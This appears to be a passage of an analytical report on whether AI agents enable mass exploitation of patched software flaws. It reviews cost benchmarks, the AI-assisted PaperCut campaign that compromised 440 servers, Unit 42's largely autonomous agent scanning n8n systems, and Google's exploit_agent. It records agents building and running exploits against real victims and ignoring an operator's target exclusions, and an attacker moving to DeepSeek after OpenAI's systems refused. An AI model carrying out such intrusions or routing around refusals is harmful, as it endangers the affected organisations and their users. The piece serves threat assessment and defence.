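*ExploitGym* tests that further step, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on it. The researchers had special access to the models with the safeguards turned off, to measure the most that the models could do. Ordinary customers would not necessarily get the same results.

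Such safeguards are much less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that one of them, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The open-weight models in the 2024 experiment had failed on much easier targets.

Epoch AI's cost is hundreds of times CVE-GENIE's $2.77, but CVE-GENIE's figure is an average over a broad mix of CVEs, while Epoch AI's is the price of a working exploit for a major web browser, which has many layers of protection. A price of $1,000 matters to someone who wants to try every new patch, but it is low for an attacker who needs only one good exploit and can use it many times.

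## Do these results mean that AI will bring mass exploitation of known flaws?

Mass exploitation means using one vulnerability against many systems in a short time, with little selection of victims. Fang and colleagues did not test this, but they wrote that LLM agents are "trivially scalable, in contrast to human labor". Others exaggerated the result more. Dark Reading claimed in a headline that GPT-4 could exploit "most vulns", but the experiment covered 15 selected ones. A survey from April 2026 calls the two scanners that scored zero "commercial", which makes the agent's success sound more impressive, but both were open-source, as the original paper states.

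### The $8.80 exploit

One argument that agents could exploit flaws on a mass scale is their low cost. GPT-4's runs cost $3.52 on average, almost all of it for input. Each run used about 347,000 tokens of web pages, logs and other text as input and produced 1,700 tokens of output. Since 40% of runs succeeded, Fang and colleagues divided $3.52 by 0.4 to get $8.80 per exploit. They assumed that a security expert earns $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes per flaw, which comes to $25, or 2.8 times as much. They presented these numbers as rough estimates, meant only to show trends.

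The weakest part of the cost comparison is the estimate that an expert would need half an hour per flaw. Nobody timed an expert on these 15 flaws, and the estimate comes from the group's earlier paper on hacking simple test websites. At $50 an hour, the agent's cost of $8.80 would pay for about ten and a half minutes of an expert's work. Rohlf found short public exploits for 11 of the flaws. A competent person might get one of those running in ten minutes, and then the agent would save no money.

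Half an hour looks far too short for a person to exploit a flaw that has no public exploit. The *CVE-Bench* researchers needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw, including set-up, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same wage. An attacker with a live target could skip some of the set-up. An agent would also need more attempts on a harder flaw, which would raise its cost. The 2.8 could easily be too low by a factor of ten, but an agent may save nothing on the easiest flaws.

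The $8.80 figure also counts repeated successes on the same flaw, which are no use to an attacker. The 75 runs cost about $264 in total and produced exploits for 13 different flaws, or roughly $20 per flaw. An attacker who stopped at the first success on each flaw would pay less, but would still need a way to check that the exploit had worked.

In a mass attack, the difference between $8.80 and $25 hardly matters, because the attacker pays for the exploit only once. Spread over 440 victims, $25 is about six cents each. Cheap exploits matter more for flaws that attackers would otherwise ignore because few systems have them or the victims have little worth stealing.

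### What an attacker has to do

A mass attack has roughly five steps:

1. Choose a flaw.
2. Build an exploit for it.
3. Find systems that run the affected software.
4. Run the exploit against them.
5. Use the access, for example to steal passwords or reach other machines on the network.

The 2024 experiment tested the second step, and it tested the fourth on one target at a time. Attackers had automated the third and fourth steps long before language models. Search services index software exposed to the internet, and an ordinary script can run a finished exploit against thousands of addresses. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, with no AI involved.

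Agents could therefore help attackers more at the beginning and end of an attack. They could shorten the time between a patch and a working exploit, and build exploits for many more flaws. They could also help after entry, where an attacker normally has to spend time on each victim because every network is different.

There is some evidence that attackers want the larger number of exploits. The Next Web described Google's finding that APT45, a North Korean state group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proofs of concept. The group was building up a stock of exploits, but the finding does not show how many it has used.

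### 440 print servers

The clearest evidence about speed comes from an attack on PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printers. On 27 August 2026 the company issued emergency patches for two flaws that, used together, let an outsider run programs on the server. SC Media reported that attackers were already exploiting them, so at least one attacker had worked out an exploit without the patch. On the defending side, security researchers and the firm Huntress used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

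The AI-assisted campaign started four days after the patch. GreyNoise, which watches attackers through a global network of sensors, had been tracking one of the servers involved since July. It describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex agent with a DeepSeek model.

On 31 August the attacker started with an empty workspace and had control of a real server in Australia just under four hours later. In that time the agents compared the patched and unpatched software, developed an exploit and helped build a private lab to test it in. The full campaign began the next morning. The attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some that GreyNoise could not name.

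Most of the intrusions did not go very far:

| What the attacker achieved | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran programs on the server | 440 | 100% |
| Harvested credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Gained control of the organisation's whole Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The 3% is a poor measure of what the agents could do after entry, because the attacker didn't follow up on every victim. When the agents took over a network, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary defences helped in some cases. For instance, a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack on at least one target.

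### What the human did

Both investigations found that a person was involved in the campaign, so its speed doesn't show that an AI ran all of it. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the attacker received a request for permission to continue about 80 minutes after the start. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by Blackpoint, a security company that stopped one of the intrusions, draws on project files the attacker left on an open web server. The agent's notes mention work "requested by user" and a long scan "interrupted by user". Blackpoint concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

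The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China. GreyNoise traced the list to earlier campaigns. The agents did not always follow it. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 servers were in places on the list, nine of them in South Africa. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep South Africa and three other countries out of new target lists, which suggests that someone had noticed the lapses.

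Ordinary scripts handled most of the repetitive work. One could process 200 targets at once and retry the failures for up to 100 rounds. Others removed unreachable systems and filtered targets by country. GreyNoise writes of "hundreds of AI agents", but the 26-second burst was probably due more to these scripts than to any model's reasoning.

The AI was more useful between runs. The notes from 1 September group 291 failed targets by cause, including 161 where the expected output never appeared and 60 where the exploit ran but could not create an administrator account. The agent could then change the code or choose which targets to retry. After one change let the tool detect whether a site used an encrypted connection, the next run completed the attack on eight more systems.

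Blackpoint argues that the saving in human effort mattered more than any new technique. That seems right, since the techniques were familiar and this sort of debugging would take one person a lot of time. But nobody has measured the saving, so we don't know how many fewer people this attacker needed. A capable team without AI might have hit the same servers in the same week.

### An agent left to choose for itself

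A smaller campaign gives a better idea of what happens with less human direction. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model in the open-source framework Hermes Agent and gave it orders over Telegram. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". Unit 42 says only that it could not recover any further instructions.

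The recovered session dates from 7 May 2026. The agent began with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit and found 84 systems running Langflow, one of which it identified as vulnerable. The exploit failed because it needed a setting that the target did not have. The agent then decided that Langflow wasn't worth pursuing, compared ten families of products, and moved to n8n, a popular automation tool. It treated the 258 GitHub stars on a public n8n exploit as a good sign.

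A search showed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems, checked the version on roughly 40, and found three that were out of date. The exploit required a form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 other systems also found no such form. The record ends there, with no systems compromised by the autonomous session.

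The same attacker did better working by hand with more conventional methods, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network product, and running commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo programming notebooks. Unit 42's figure of more than 460 targets covers both the manual and the AI attacks, so quoting it as the number that the AI attacked would be misleading. The total may be higher, because the attacker had deleted a list of other targets.

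Unit 42 writes that the agent's "margin of failure was narrow", since only the targets' settings had saved them. This is partly fair. The agent found no open form on about 50 systems, but up to 6% of the full list of 25,209, or around 1,500 systems, could still have had one, although only those on old versions would be vulnerable. But the agent chose to check so few systems, probably to save computing costs, and an ordinary script could have checked the whole list. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis" in minutes, which assumes a human who does not use scripts.

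Safeguards had some effect on the choice of model in the PaperCut campaign, and Unit 42 thinks they did in this one too. The attacker had also tried Western tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The attacker could still use DeepSeek, as the PaperCut attacker did.

### From patch to attack with nobody in between

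In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but two months later it said it had. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls the change "a significant threshold", and a shorter Google post is titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left exposed. As Riley describes it, the program keeps comparing the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identifies a likely flaw, a language model drafts an exploit and the program runs it. This links the first, second and fourth steps of a mass attack without a person approving each one. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

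How well it worked is less clear. The server held data stolen from victims, but that alone does not show that the AI-built exploits succeeded, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden access on websites. Google also thinks autonomous tools are easier to detect for now because they leave many traces.

The choice to work from patches is more informative. Google believes attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-day flaws than to search for zero-days. This is consistent with the benchmarks, where agents usually scored better when they knew where the flaw was.

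In all three cases, researchers learned much of what they know from a server that was left open. In Unit 42's case, the agent left it open by starting a file server in the wrong folder. The public record may therefore overrepresent careless attackers, and more careful ones could be doing better or using AI much less.

### Most flaws still go unused

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting a larger share of known flaws than before, which suggests that they lack more than cheap exploits. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck. The catalogue had gained more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

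The 1.4% share is less reassuring than it sounds because the total number of flaws doubled, so the share comes to around 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with at most about 700 the year before. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. But many of the new entries may be minor flaws that AI tools found and no attacker would want, which would keep the share down whatever attackers were doing. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure mass exploitation, since a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against 400.

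By 26 October 2026, attackers had used two critical PHP flaws to break into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The flaws had seemed well suited to a mass attack. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and word of the flaws leaked before its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

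So a severe flaw, a huge number of targets and capable AI models were not enough to produce a visible mass attack within five days. But this is one unusual case. The publicity probably made owners patch or restrict their sites much faster than normal, and some intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

Most patches get far less attention. Moody's, the credit-rating company, put the median time to patch exploited flaws at 87 days. That is about twice Verizon's figure of 43 days, perhaps because the two looked at different companies and flaws.

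A long patch gap makes an early exploit more valuable. If an organisation takes the full 87 days to patch, an exploit ready on day 30 threatens it for 57 days, and one ready on day 1 threatens it for 86, about 50% longer. An organisation that takes a week to patch goes from no exposure to six days. Faster exploits therefore remove some of the protection that prompt patching used to give, while the slowest organisations were already exposed for weeks. The PaperCut attacker began four days after the fix came out, so an owner who waited until the following weekend to patch was too late.
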